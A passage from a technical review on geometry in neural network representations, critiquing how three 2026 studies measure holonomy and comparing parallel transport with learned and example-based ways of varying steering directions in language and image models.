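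The estimates can still be useful for transport. If a layer stretches the narrow direction of a thin strip a hundredfold, the strip is two-dimensional before and after, but a neighbourhood that looked like a line may now look like a surface. Local principal component analysis also works at a finite scale, so it should use the number of directions visible at that scale.

The choice of scale can change what a neighbourhood contains. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, studied activations at the last token of 10,000 text passages, varying the number of different nouns in that position. Activations for the same noun cluster together, especially in early and middle layers. With 100 nouns and 100 passages for each, an activation's 128 nearest neighbours must include at least 29 from other nouns. In all eight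 models tested, the estimated dimension changed at the scale this calculation predicts.

When transport is estimated from sampled activations, a small neighbourhood may capture how context changes one word, while a larger one may also capture differences between words. Fitting one tangent space to both kinds of variation would mix their directions.

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that activations form flat cones of various dimensions that meet along their edges. This follows if each activation is a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. Near an edge, an activation's neighbours may come from several cones.

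One test used a small network whose geometry could be worked out. The network had a 16-dimensional residual stream and learned two tasks at once, adding numbers modulo 53 and reconstructing a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. It represented the first task with two circles in a four-dimensional space and the second with eight linear directions. Local principal components gave noisy tangent spaces because neighbouring activations came from different pieces of the representation space. A second method, which fitted tangent spaces to the input embeddings and carried them forward with the network's derivatives, recovered the true structure almost perfectly.

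In high dimensions, local principal components need an amount of data that Mackey and colleagues call "prohibitive". The second method does not need a large set of activations from the layer, but it describes how activations would respond to hypothetical changes in the input, and it may miss shapes that first appear in the middle layers, such as the circle of weekdays. Its results also can't be checked against a known answer in large language models.

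Designed inputs avoid some of these difficulties. In the number experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, researchers can generate as many lists as they like around any mean and standard deviation. They know in advance that the surface of average activations has at most two dimensions, so halving the radius takes only four times as many samples.

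## Measurements of holonomy in neural networks

Three 2026 studies report holonomy in trained networks. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis measured it in image classifiers, Javidnia in the language model Llama 3.2 3B, and Richards, in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, in Gemma 2 2B. All three formulas have a problem. As printed, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis's formula gives zero for every network, and Javidnia's depends on arbitrary choices of sign. Richards's formula detects a rotation but multiplies it by a factor that varies from plane to plane.

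The studies also send different things around different loops.

| Study | Where the loop lies | What goes around it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevetlidis and Pavlidis | The pixels of an image | Clouds of nearby activations | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Javidnia | Neighbouring clusters of activations | 32 coordinates per cluster | 0.554, where unrelated rotations give about 1 |
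| Richards | A flat plane in activation space | Two directions in that plane | 26% less for planes of active features |

*Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) also describes a holonomy estimator, but for a transformer's parameters rather than its activations.

### A circle of images

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis trained a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and a larger one, ResNet-18, on small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each test image, they found the 512 most similar training images and used them to choose a plane in pixel space. They then made 12 slightly altered versions of the test image, arranged in a circle around it in that plane, and recorded the activations at one layer.

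Each step around the circle needs a rotation, which they estimate as follows.

1. Standardise the activations, then find the midpoint between the activations at the two ends of the step.
2. From a pool of other images, take the k activations nearest to this midpoint, and subtract their weighted average. This gives a cloud X for the start of the step and a cloud Y for the end.
3. Keep the q directions in which the clouds vary most.
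4. Find the rotation that best matches X to Y (Procrustes alignment).

The product of the 12 rotations is a matrix H. With p coordinates in the layer, the score is

h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p)

using the Frobenius norm. It is 0 if nothing turns and 1 if every direction reverses, and a random rotation scores about 0.71.

For circles of radius 0.1, the average score was 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the first hidden layer of the digit network and 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ in the second. The two tested layers of ResNet-18 scored 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. These rotations are tiny. In the digit network's first hidden layer, which has 512 coordinates, the score corresponds to a turn of at most 0.0012° in any plane.

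### Aligning a cloud with itself

In the formulas of Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, X and Y are the same matrix. Both contain the same k activations minus the same average, because the method looks up the neighbours only once, at the midpoint. The alignment then starts from

XᵀWX

where W is a diagonal matrix of positive weights. This matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its singular value decomposition is UΣUᵀ, and the best rotation is UUᵀ = I. Restricting the cloud to q directions doesn't change this, as long as the cloud varies in all of them. Every step therefore gives the identity, and so does every loop in every network.

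The paper contains most of this argument. Its proof that a linear network has zero holonomy relies on the clouds X and Y being equal, which makes each rotation the identity. But X and Y are equal whether or not the network is linear. The ICLR 2026 version has the same formula. The promised code would show whether the program differs from the formula, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to be public.

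If the program follows the formula, the reported scores are rounding errors. Neural networks usually compute with about seven significant digits, so errors near 10⁻⁷ are normal. The paper's own checks support this reading. A "loop" made of one repeated image can't produce holonomy, yet it scored 3.08 × 10⁻⁷ in the first digit layer, and circles with radii from 0.001 to 0.02 scored slightly less. The largest score, in the second digit layer, is about nine times the repeated-image score, but the paper doesn't report a repeated-image score for that layer.

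The scores rise with the radius, but rotation from curvature would rise in proportion to the enclosed area, and the scores do not. In the first digit layer, the fitted line's value at a radius of zero is about three quarters of the score at radius 0.1. In the second ResNet layer, the fitted slope accounts for less than 0.1% of the score at that radius.

One variant compared two different clouds by finding separate neighbours for each end of a step. The score rose by 0.22, about 350,000 times the usual score. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis treat this as an error that shared neighbours prevent. They are right that this score is unreliable, because Procrustes alignment pairs points by their order in each cloud, and here the paired points come from different images. But sharing the neighbours also removes any real rotation.

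At least two changes would repair the method. One is to use Singer and Wu's procedure, which fits a separate tangent space at each end and aligns the two bases, so it doesn't require pairing points. Another is to apply the same small change to all the neighbouring images and align their activations before the change with their activations after it. This would measure how the network's response to its inputs turns, which is closer to what the paper describes.

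A separate experiment is harder to explain. The researchers shifted a digit one pixel right, down, left and up again, and compared two small networks. One treats shifted images nearly the same as the originals and scored 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. The other loses this property because of its pooling and how it handles the image's edges, and scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The paper describes no special estimator for this test, and the estimator it does print should give zero for both networks.

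The second score may have come from a version of the program that compares two different clouds. It could also reflect rounding error, which small singular values magnify. If the smallest singular value is about a thousandth of the largest, errors of 10⁻⁷ can grow to about 10⁻⁴.

### Holonomy and robustness

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also reported that holonomy is related to robustness. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10, using four training methods with five random seeds each, and tested them on altered images. The alterations were attacks (small changes to the pixels chosen to cause mistakes), blur, noise and changes of colour.

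| Accuracy on | Correlation with the holonomy score | Correlation after controlling for accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks | 0.805 | 0.223 |
| Ten-step attacks | 0.809 | 0.276 |
| Blur, noise and colour changes | −0.785 | 0.027 |

In regressions that included accuracy on unaltered images, holonomy was not a significant predictor of any of the three (p = 0.25 to 0.91).

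The first column of correlations depends heavily on one training method. Networks trained on attacked images had the highest holonomy, 4.74 × 10⁻⁷, against 3.04 to 3.46 × 10⁻⁷ for the other three methods. They also behaved very unusually, classifying 68% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 12% of unaltered images, when guessing would get 10%. Across the averages for the four methods, the correlation between holonomy and accuracy under this attack is 0.94. Without the networks trained on attacked images, it is 0.27, although three points can't establish much either way.

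Rounding errors could produce such a pattern, because their size depends on the matrices in the calculation, which differ between training methods. A correlation with robustness would therefore not show that the score measures holonomy, even if it remained after controlling for accuracy.

### Loops through clusters of activations

Javidnia's method is more relevant to steering because its loops pass through regions that a language model's activations occupy. The study used about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, recorded as the model processed encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code.

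1. Sort the activations into 128 clusters, and link clusters whose centres are close together.
2. In each cluster u, find the 32 directions in which the activations vary most. These form a basis Bᵤ.
3. For two linked clusters u and v, take the activations near their border and write each one in both bases. Fit a linear map that predicts the v-coordinates from the u-coordinates, and let Q be the rotation or reflection closest to it.
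4. Make a second map from u to v using only the bases. This is P, the rotation or reflection closest to BᵥᵀBᵤ.
5. For each link, compute g = PᵀQ, and multiply these matrices around a loop to get h.

The score is

D = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k)

where k = 32. If h turns vectors by the same angle θ in each of 16 perpendicular planes, D equals √(1 − cos θ), which gives a way to translate the scores into angles.

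| Model | Layer | Loops | Mean D | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 24 | 0.668 | 56° |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 76 | 0.578 | 48° |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 101 | 0.430 | 35° |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 84 | 0.554 | 46° |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 85 | 0.607 | 51° |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 80 | 0.588 | 49° |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16 | 61 | 0.690 | 58° |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 80 | 0.546 | 45° |
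| Llama 3.2 3B, random bases | 16 | 84 | 1.002 | 90° |

Taken at face value, these effects are large. A steering direction that rotated by 46° when carried around a loop would have a cosine similarity of only 0.69 with the original.

### The effect of an arbitrary sign

P and Q both convert u-coordinates to v-coordinates. Pᵀ reverses P, so g = PᵀQ goes from u to v and back to u. The matrix for the next link in the loop starts from v-coordinates, so multiplying it by g treats u-coordinates as v-coordinates, although the two bases are different.

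In Singer and Wu's procedure, a change of basis cancels out around a loop. If one replaces each basis Bᵤ by BᵤSᵤ, where Sᵤ is a rotation or reflection, a transport matrix from u to v becomes

Sᵥᵀ g Sᵤ

Javidnia's theorem that the score doesn't depend on the bases assumes this rule. But under the same replacement, PᵀQ becomes

Sᵤᵀ PᵀQ Sᵤ

and the S matrices for different clusters do not cancel.

For example, suppose each cluster has only two coordinates, and the matrices for the three links of a loop are rotations by 20°, −20° and 0°. Their product is the identity, so D = 0. Principal components have arbitrary signs, so a researcher could just as well reverse one of the two basis vectors in the second cluster. This turns the rotation by −20° into one by 20°. The product is now a rotation by 40° and D = 0.48, although the activations and the model are the same.

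A correct calculation would multiply only the P matrices around a loop, which gives Singer and Wu's alignment of neighbouring tangent spaces, or only the Q matrices, which gives transport based on the fitted maps. Neither result depends on the signs. Javidnia's code is public, so other researchers could make this correction, or randomly reverse signs in the existing calculation to see how much the scores change.

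A positive value of the printed score D does show that the maps P and Q differ on at least one link, because D would be zero in any bases if they were equal on every link. Javidnia also measures the disagreement on each link separately. The average cosine is 0.92, equivalent to a rotation by about 23° in every plane. If the disagreements on different links have unrelated directions, their average cosines multiply, and the product over four or five links is about 0.69, equivalent to the 46° reported for whole loops. The loop scores may therefore add little to the scores for single links.

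The disagreement between P and Q is not evidence of curvature either. Activations vary in many more than 32 directions, and the fitted map depends on how activations along the other directions covary with those along the chosen 32. Q can therefore differ from P even if the activations fill a flat space.

### Controls that cannot reveal the problem

Javidnia ran more checks than the other two studies, but most of them would give the same result whether or not the edge matrices were valid transports. For instance, one can choose new coordinates in each cluster so that the matrices on a connected set of edges without loops all become the identity. Each remaining edge then closes one loop, and its matrix equals the product around that loop. In Llama the two agreed to about one part in a million. This confirms that the program multiplies matrices correctly, but the equality holds algebraically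 for any set of rotations, including those from random bases.

The scores were also stable. Rerunning the later stages with five random seeds gave means between 0.545 and 0.558, and resampling the activations near the borders changed individual loops' scores by about 0.02 to 0.03. But stable scores could still depend on how the signs of the principal components were chosen. A program that chooses the signs by a fixed rule will usually make the same choice every time, and even if the signs changed, an average over 84 loops could stay about the same.

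In the random-bases control, Javidnia replaced the 32 directions in each cluster by random ones. The score rose to 1.002, which is what unrelated rotations should give. The formula for D can be written as

D² = 1 − tr(h)/k

where tr(h), the sum of the diagonal entries, averages about zero for a random rotation. The paper says that D cannot exceed 1, but the maximum is √2, so the control's highest value of 1.045 is not an error in the calculation.

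The control gives an upper reference for the scores. Unlike the flat data in the previous section, it doesn't show what score to expect from estimation error alone.

Some evidence suggests that estimation error matters. When Javidnia removed links whose fitted maps had a singular value below 0.02, the mean score fell from 0.554 to 0.456. But the number of loops also fell, from 84 to 17, so the lower mean may only reflect which loops remained.

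### Planes of active features

Richards measured holonomy in much smaller loops to test a prediction about the directions found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. In Richards's SAE, about 82 features are active for a typical activation. The prediction was that planes spanned by active features would have more holonomy than other planes, which would make holonomy a sign of where meaning is concentrated.

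The study used 390 activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each taken from the last token of a different 64-token passage. For each activation, Richards compared a plane spanned by two strongly active features with a mixed plane, spanned by one active feature and one inactive feature chosen at random. Planes spanned by two random directions served only as background. Richards fixed the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before looking at the results, and made the data and code public.

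Each loop is a small circle in one of these planes, with a radius of 0.6% of the activation's length. In activation space the plane is flat, so transport with the Euclidean metric would turn nothing. Richards instead used a pullback metric based on the next layer. With d₁ and d₂ as the columns of a matrix D, and J as the derivative of the next layer's output, the metric on the plane is

M = (JD)ᵀ(JD)

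The next layer bends the flat plane into a curved surface. Richards carries vectors around the loop by repeatedly projecting them onto the surface's tangent planes, which approximates Levi-Civita transport.

After a full circuit, the two directions have undergone a linear map T. Richards reads off the angle from its entries and divides by the enclosed area:

θ = ½ (T₂₁ − T₁₂)

H = |θ| / (ρ² √det M)

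where ρ is the radius of the circle. (The area omits a factor of π, which is the same for every plane.)

Planes of active features had 26% less holonomy than mixed planes (95% confidence interval 14% to 36%), the opposite of the prediction. Richards had decided in advance that a difference of 25% would count as material.

A later check supports the claim that the method detects curvature. Richards halved and doubled the radius of each of eight loops, and fitted the angle against the radius for each one. The angle grew in proportion to the radius raised to a power between 1.989 and 2.005, close to the power of 2 that curvature requires. Neither of the other two studies passes a test like this.

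### A rotation read in a stretched frame

The formula for θ gives the angle of a small rotation only if d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and equally long under the metric M. In general they are neither. Suppose the next layer doubles the length of d₁, leaves d₂ unchanged, and keeps the two at right angles, so that M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose we then rotate everything by a small angle ψ.

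The vector d₁ has length 2, so its tip moves sideways by 2ψ, which is 2ψ units of d₂. The vector d₂ has length 1, so its tip moves by ψ, but this is only ψ/2 units of d₁ because those units are twice as long. Hence T₂₁ = 2ψ and T₁₂ = −ψ/2, and the formula gives

θ = ½ (2ψ + ψ/2) = 1.25ψ

For any metric M, the same reasoning gives

θ = ψ × tr M / (2√det M)

The factor is 1 if M is a multiple of the identity and greater than 1 otherwise. In the example it is 1.25, so two planes with the same curvature would differ by exactly the amount Richards chose as the threshold for a material effect.

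This error could account for the whole result. If the next layer stretched both directions of every active plane equally, but stretched one direction of every mixed plane 2.24 times as much as the other, active planes would appear to have 26% less holonomy than mixed planes even if their curvature were the same. The error could also hide a larger difference. Checking the area law can't distinguish these cases, because the error multiplies the angle by the same factor at every radius of a small loop.

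The correction requires only the 2 × 2 matrix M, which Richards already computed for every plane to find its area. One can either divide θ by the factor or replace T with M^½ T M^(−½) before computing the angle.

A stretched frame also makes a pure rotation look like a distortion. In the example, the entries 2ψ and −ψ/2 have different sizes, so Richards's method would record the rotation partly as shear. Richards found that differences in the overall size of T − I explained 40% of the variation in the gap between active and mixed planes, and concluded that shear might be a cause of the result. But some of this relationship is automatic because T − I includes the rotation, and some of the apparent shear may come from the choice of frame.

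Richards also adjusted for two other differences between the planes: the ordinary angle between their directions, and how well the SAE reconstructs the activations on the loop. The estimate stayed at −0.29439 on a logarithmic scale, to five decimal places. The adjustment could not change the estimate because Richards subtracted the average from each difference first. A least-squares fit always passes through the average of the data, so the estimated effect equals the plain average gap, whatever one adjusts for. Controlling for these differences would require estimating the gap for two planes with the same angle and reconstruction error.

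Even a corrected version would leave the cause of the difference open, as Richards acknowledges. The active planes contain the strongest usable pair of features, while the mixed planes contain one feature that is inactive at that point. The two kinds of plane therefore differ in feature strength and in the number of active features, and possibly also in meaning.

The centres of the loops are not real activations either. To compare planes fairly, Richards moved each activation until its component in the plane had one of two standard sizes. This typically put the centre 11 loop radii from the original activation for active planes and 14 for mixed ones. Differences in this distance explained less than 1% of the variation in the gap, but activations at the centres may still be unlike any that the model produces.

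The study's main limitation for steering is its choice of surface. The loops lie in planes spanned by pairs of directions and do not follow the activation manifold. The study shows that one layer of Gemma bends such planes so that, under this metric, transport within them depends on the route. It doesn't measure whether the model's own activations lie on an intrinsically curved surface.

The loops are also much smaller than a strong steering intervention. Rotating an activation by 15° while keeping its length fixed moves it by about 26% of its length, or 43 loop radii. The area law describes only loops small enough for the curvature to be roughly constant, so it may not apply at that scale. If it did, a loop of that radius would turn vectors by nearly 1,900 times as much.

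### Holonomy that a network has and holonomy that it uses

Even a reliable measurement of holonomy would not show that it affects what a network does. *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* (Grover and Bourgerie, 2026) tests whether it does in networks with a built-in connection. A sheaf neural network processes graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In the paper's version, each node has two-dimensional vectors and each edge has a learned rotation, which the network applies whenever it passes a vector along that edge. The holonomy of a triangle is the product of the rotations on its three edges, so it can be computed directly instead of estimated from samples.

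They trained three-layer networks to count the triangles in a graph. In a simplified version of the network, a vector that takes three steps around an isolated triangle returns to its starting node from both directions, multiplied in total by

2 cos θ

where θ is the triangle's holonomy. The factor is 2 if the connection is flat, 1.41 if θ is 45° and 0 if it is 90°. The network could therefore use holonomy as a signal. But holonomy also has a cost, because no non-zero vector can then agree with its neighbours all the way around the triangle, and repeated averaging gradually removes vectors that don't.

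Training produced holonomy. The average angle rose from 1.2° in networks trained on 30 graphs to 44.7° in networks trained on 3,000. The researchers then replaced only the rotations in the trained networks and measured how much the mean squared error increased. (Always guessing the average count would give an error of about 1.) The table shows the results for networks trained on 1,000 graphs.

| Replacement | Holonomy afterwards | Average increase in error |
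|---|---|---|
| A flat connection fitted to the learned one | None | 1.53 |
| The same rotations, shuffled between edges | Changed | 1.67 |
| No rotation on any edge | None | 1.96 |

With 30 or 100 training graphs, the replacements made almost no difference. With 1,000 or more, they did serious damage, so the trained networks clearly relied on their connections.

However, this doesn't show that the networks relied on holonomy. Shuffling preserves every individual rotation, yet it does about as much damage as the flat replacement, which removes all holonomy. The flat replacement also changes individual rotations, and therefore all the later calculations. A network may have learned to depend on particular rotations on particular edges, in which case any large change to them would make it fail.

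Other results are evidence against the idea that the networks use holonomy to count. Networks trained from the start without rotations could do better than those with learned rotations, and reached an error of 0.18 with 3,000 graphs. Across 20 trained networks, those whose holonomy had grown more were not more accurate. Among networks with the same amount of training data, holonomy also did not predict how much damage the flat connection would do.

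Grover and Bourgerie then trained networks on random graphs in which every node has exactly six edges, so the networks could not use the number of edges at each node to predict the number of triangles. These networks also developed holonomy, but they counted triangles no better than always guessing the average.

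## Transport compared with other ways of varying a steering direction

An operator can vary the steering direction from one activation to the next without parallel transport, either by training a network to supply the direction or by computing it at each point from labelled examples. Such methods already work in language models, and some outperform fixed vectors by a wide margin. Transport might add a way to get directions in regions without labelled examples, but no published study appears to have tested this within one layer of a language model.

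### Fields trained on behaviour

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network to produce the direction. Their method, FLAS, takes an activation h, a time t and a short description c of the concept, and returns a velocity v(h, t, c). It then moves the activation in N steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The total time T sets the steering strength. If v is the same vector δ for every activation and time, the steps move h to h + Tδ, which is ordinary steering.

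The language model stays frozen. Training on about 16,000 concepts adjusts v until the steered model gives high probability to example responses that express each concept. Training therefore fits the field to behaviour and needs no estimate of a manifold.

On AxBench, a steering benchmark, a language model judge gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, one each for concept expression, instruction following and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores for two Gemma 2 models. HyperSteer is an earlier method in which a network predicts a single displacement.

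| Method | 2B, familiar concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, familiar concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS has 98 million trained parameters in the smaller model, so its lead over a difference in means comes from much more than a varying direction. Comparing FLAS with itself at different numbers of steps is clearer. On new concepts in the 2B model, it scored 0.837 with one step, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten.

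Jin and colleagues also found that the steering paths bend. In a ten-step version with large T, the early steps had cosines below 0.25 with the later ones. This bending isn't evidence of a curved space, because v depends on time as well as on the activation. For example, a field that pushes all activations equally, east for the first half of the time and north for the second half, produces bent paths but gives every activation the same total displacement.

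Differences between token positions are better evidence that a single steering vector is too simple. The total displacements at different positions had an average cosine of only 0.294. But the network also lets positions exchange information, so two identical activations in different texts can receive different directions. No rule that depends only on the point in activation space, including any steering field built by transport, could reproduce this.

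Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, drop the steering vector altogether. They train small changes to the attention weights on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the same changes then affect activations differently in different contexts. On AxBench concepts outside the training data, this method beat prompting in all six models tested, for example by 1.62 to 0.97 in Llama 3.2 3B. (Their scores aren't comparable with those in the table, since prompting scored 1.05 in their test of Gemma 2 2B.)

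### Fields computed from labelled examples

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* keeps more of the geometry. Its method, COBRAS, rescales activations to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere. Let pᵢ be labelled activations with the wanted behaviour and nⱼ labelled activations without it. The direction at x is

v(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ Log(x, pᵢ) − Σⱼ bⱼ Log(x, nⱼ)

where the weights aᵢ add up to 1, and so do the bⱼ. The field pulls x towards the wanted examples and pushes it away from the others. Examples near x get more weight. The weights also depend on a Schrödinger bridge, which is the most likely way for randomly diffusing points to travel from one set of examples to the other. Each step follows a geodesic:

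xₖ₊₁ = Exp(xₖ, Δ v(xₖ)/‖v(xₖ)‖)

At the end, the method restores the original norm. The step length Δ shrinks if the activation already points towards the wanted behaviour.

The truthfulness test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the main score, the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. The fixed vector comes from Contrastive Activation Addition.

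| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 69.7 |

The fixed vector alone achieves between 59% and 89% of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from adjusting the strength, although replacing the spherical geometry with a flat one lowered performance in Llama.

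COBRAS also has a gate for unfamiliar prompts. It scores how well the labelled examples cover a prompt and compares the score with those of reference prompts. Steering stays at full strength until coverage falls past a chosen percentile of the reference scores, then weakens, and stops completely if the prompt has less coverage than every reference. COBRAS therefore doesn't steer prompts that are far from its labelled examples. The gate largely preserved the models' accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge.

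*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* presents a method for learning the path that a concept follows through an image generator's activation space. The researchers generated images of five ordered stages, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, from the same random noise so that little else would change. One network, e, learns to estimate an activation's position z = e(x) along the path, and another, γ, learns the path. Together they give the displacement γ(z + α) − γ(z) described earlier, which reduces to a fixed vector if the path is straight.

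In the image generator FLUX.1-schnell, the curved path performed better than a straight one fitted to the same data. It scored 0.170 rather than 0.108 on how well the change in the image matches the change in the text, and it had a lower FID, a distance between sets of images, at 28.6 rather than 47.9. The curved path also extended better to later stages that the researchers had left out of the fit.

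The displacement depends on x only through the number e(x), so two different faces at the same stage of curliness get the same vector. The method varies the direction with the stage of curliness, but it carries the vector from one face to another as ordinary steering does, with its coordinates unchanged.

### Directions where there are no labels

If an operator has labelled examples of refusal for one kind of request but none for another, COBRAS would weaken or stop steering on the second kind. Transport could carry the direction estimated from the first kind to the second, using only unlabelled activations along the path between them, which can be collected by running the model on ordinary text.

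A learned field can generalise too. FLAS did almost as well on new concepts as on familiar ones, and its training rewards the behaviour the operator wants. Parallel transport only keeps a vector constant under a chosen connection, which may not preserve the vector's steering effect.

This reply is strong, but existing tests don't settle whether it is right. The AxBench tests withheld concepts and individual prompts, but not a whole region of activation space, which is the case where transport might help. Learned fields also need a lot of data before they generalise. FLAS overtook prompting on new concepts only when trained on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. Transport could start from a single labelled contrast, although on a manifold with many dimensions it might need an impractical number of unlabelled activations.

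### Vectors carried between images

Researchers have used transport in image models since at least 2017, when Shao, Kumar and Fletcher studied variational autoencoders in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*. The generator turns a latent code of 32 numbers into an image, and the images it can produce form a curved surface in the space of pixels. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher carried vectors along this surface by repeated projection.

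One study used transport to complete analogies between faces. It took the geodesic from an average blond face with its mouth closed to one with its mouth open, carried the geodesic's initial velocity to another closed-mouth face, and followed a new geodesic from there. A simpler method, subtracting the two averages' latent codes and adding the difference to the third face's code, produced almost the same images.

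Other tests also found little curvature. Shao and colleagues measured how well distances grouped faces by hair colour and mouth position. Geodesic distances scored 0.778, and straight-line distances between codes scored 0.764. For house numbers, the scores were 0.9025 and 0.9021. They tested only one type of network on two sets of images, and warned that other models might be more curved.

However, their result doesn't support using fixed vectors in activation space. The simple method kept a vector's coordinates fixed in the latent code, and the generator then bent the vector to follow the surface. A fixed vector of pixel changes would not have been bent this way. Ordinary steering of a language model is closer to the pixel version, because it is done without a code in which the activation manifold is flat.

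In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) moved editing directions between images in diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps. They found a direction that edited one image, for example by making straight hair curly, and wanted to reuse it on other images without searching again. Their tangent space at each image contains the directions in which an internal layer's activations change most when the input changes.

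One method is called parallel transport, but it assumes that the layer is flat and projects the direction only once, onto the tangent space at the new image. Edits transferred well at the start of the process, when the tangent spaces of different images were most alike, but the results were less satisfactory with 60% of the process left, when those spaces differed more.

A single projection is weakest in this situation. On the globe, projecting the eastward vector at longitude 0° onto the ground at 90° east gives a zero vector, whereas transporting it along the equator preserves its full length. The poor edits therefore don't show that step-by-step transport would have failed.

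Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, did use true parallel transport in a diffusion model. They wanted to copy edits from an older type of image generator, which offers precise controls but reproduces real photographs imperfectly. For each photograph they made an imperfect copy and an edited version of the copy, then recorded the diffusion model's internal state for all three, rescaled to length 1. The logarithm map from the copy to its edited version gives the edit, ξ. If p is the state for the copy and q the state for the photograph, transport along the geodesic between them is

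ξ → ξ − (ξ·q)/(1 + p·q) × (p + q)

Taking the logarithm directly from the photograph to the edited copy would have mixed the edit with the copying errors.

Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict the transported vectors, so editing a new photograph requires no transport. On human faces, their method reached an FID of 26.8, against 53.9 for the method it builds on. Their ablation added the network, the spherical geometry and a way to limit accumulated errors, one after another, but it didn't include a network trained on untransported vectors, so the gain can't be attributed to transport.

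One reason to expect a small contribution from transport is that, along a geodesic on a sphere, it turns only the part of the vector that points along the route. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction unrelated to the route typically has a component along it of 1/64 its length. After being transported through 30°, such a vector has a cosine of 0.99997 with the original. If activations filled the whole sphere, transport would therefore hardly differ from ordinary steering for most directions. It can matter much more on a surface with few dimensions, where a large part of a tangent vector is likely to lie along the route.

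### Vectors carried between models and layers

Other studies carry vectors from one network to another, or from one layer to a later one. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) uses a special case of the coordinate changes that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe. In models such as Llama and Qwen, one can reorder the activation coordinates and flip any of their signs, as long as one changes the weights and steering vectors to match.

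Sweeney relabelled copies of a model in a known way, fine-tuned them separately, and tried to recover the correspondence between two runs from their activations. One method matched the two final models directly. The other matched each saved model with the one saved two training steps later, then composed these matches through the shared starting model. The table gives the percentage of coordinates recovered, averaged over 18 pairs of runs.

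| Model | Training steps | One endpoint match | Composed local matches | Initial relabelling kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 200 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,500 | 60.3 | 91.1 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 200 | 70.8 | 88.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,500 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 100 |

Composition usually helped, but one bad local match can corrupt every later step. In the worst Llama run, two of the 750 local matches misplaced 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 coordinates, and the composed map recovered only 0.29%. The last column is perfect because fine-tuning never reordered the coordinates, so refitting nothing worked best. The local matches also form chains without loops, so they can't show whether the result depends on the route.

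These scores count coordinates and don't measure steering. In a separate experiment, Sweeney used single matches to carry sentiment steering vectors between Qwen2.5 1.5B and its mathematical descendant. From the base model to the mathematical one, the best-fitting rotation raised the vector's effect from 1.176 to 1.342. From the mathematical model to the base one, it lowered the effect from 0.938 to 0.794. Nobody has yet reported steering with a vector carried by the composed matches.

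Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, followed steering vectors through the layers of Gemma 2 9B, which they had fine-tuned to report when someone was steering it. They added a vector v at layer 28 and measured how it had changed the activation by layer 41, the last. They predicted this change with one linear map and a constant:

change at layer 41 ≈ Av + b

The map's parameters, A and b, were fitted on 140 concepts. On 28 others, the predicted change had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual change, compared with 0.44 for only rescaling v. A similar map worked almost as well in the model before fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of 0.79.

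Rescaling is a weak baseline. By layer 41, the changes for different concepts had turned towards a shared direction, and those for 18 new concepts had cosines of about 0.75 with it. The constant b could therefore account for most of the 0.85 without any information about v. When the researchers added the predicted change directly at layer 41, the model's probability of reporting steering was 0.503, compared with 0.502 from steering at layer 28 and 0.326 from adding the original vector at layer 41. Since the report depends on the shared direction, adding the same vector for every concept might have passed this test too.

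Neither study addresses how to carry a direction between two points in the same layer. The closest work is Modenbach's connection, but it concerns errors from sampling tokens, and its transport formula holds only while the same two tokens remain the most likely.

### A two-route experiment

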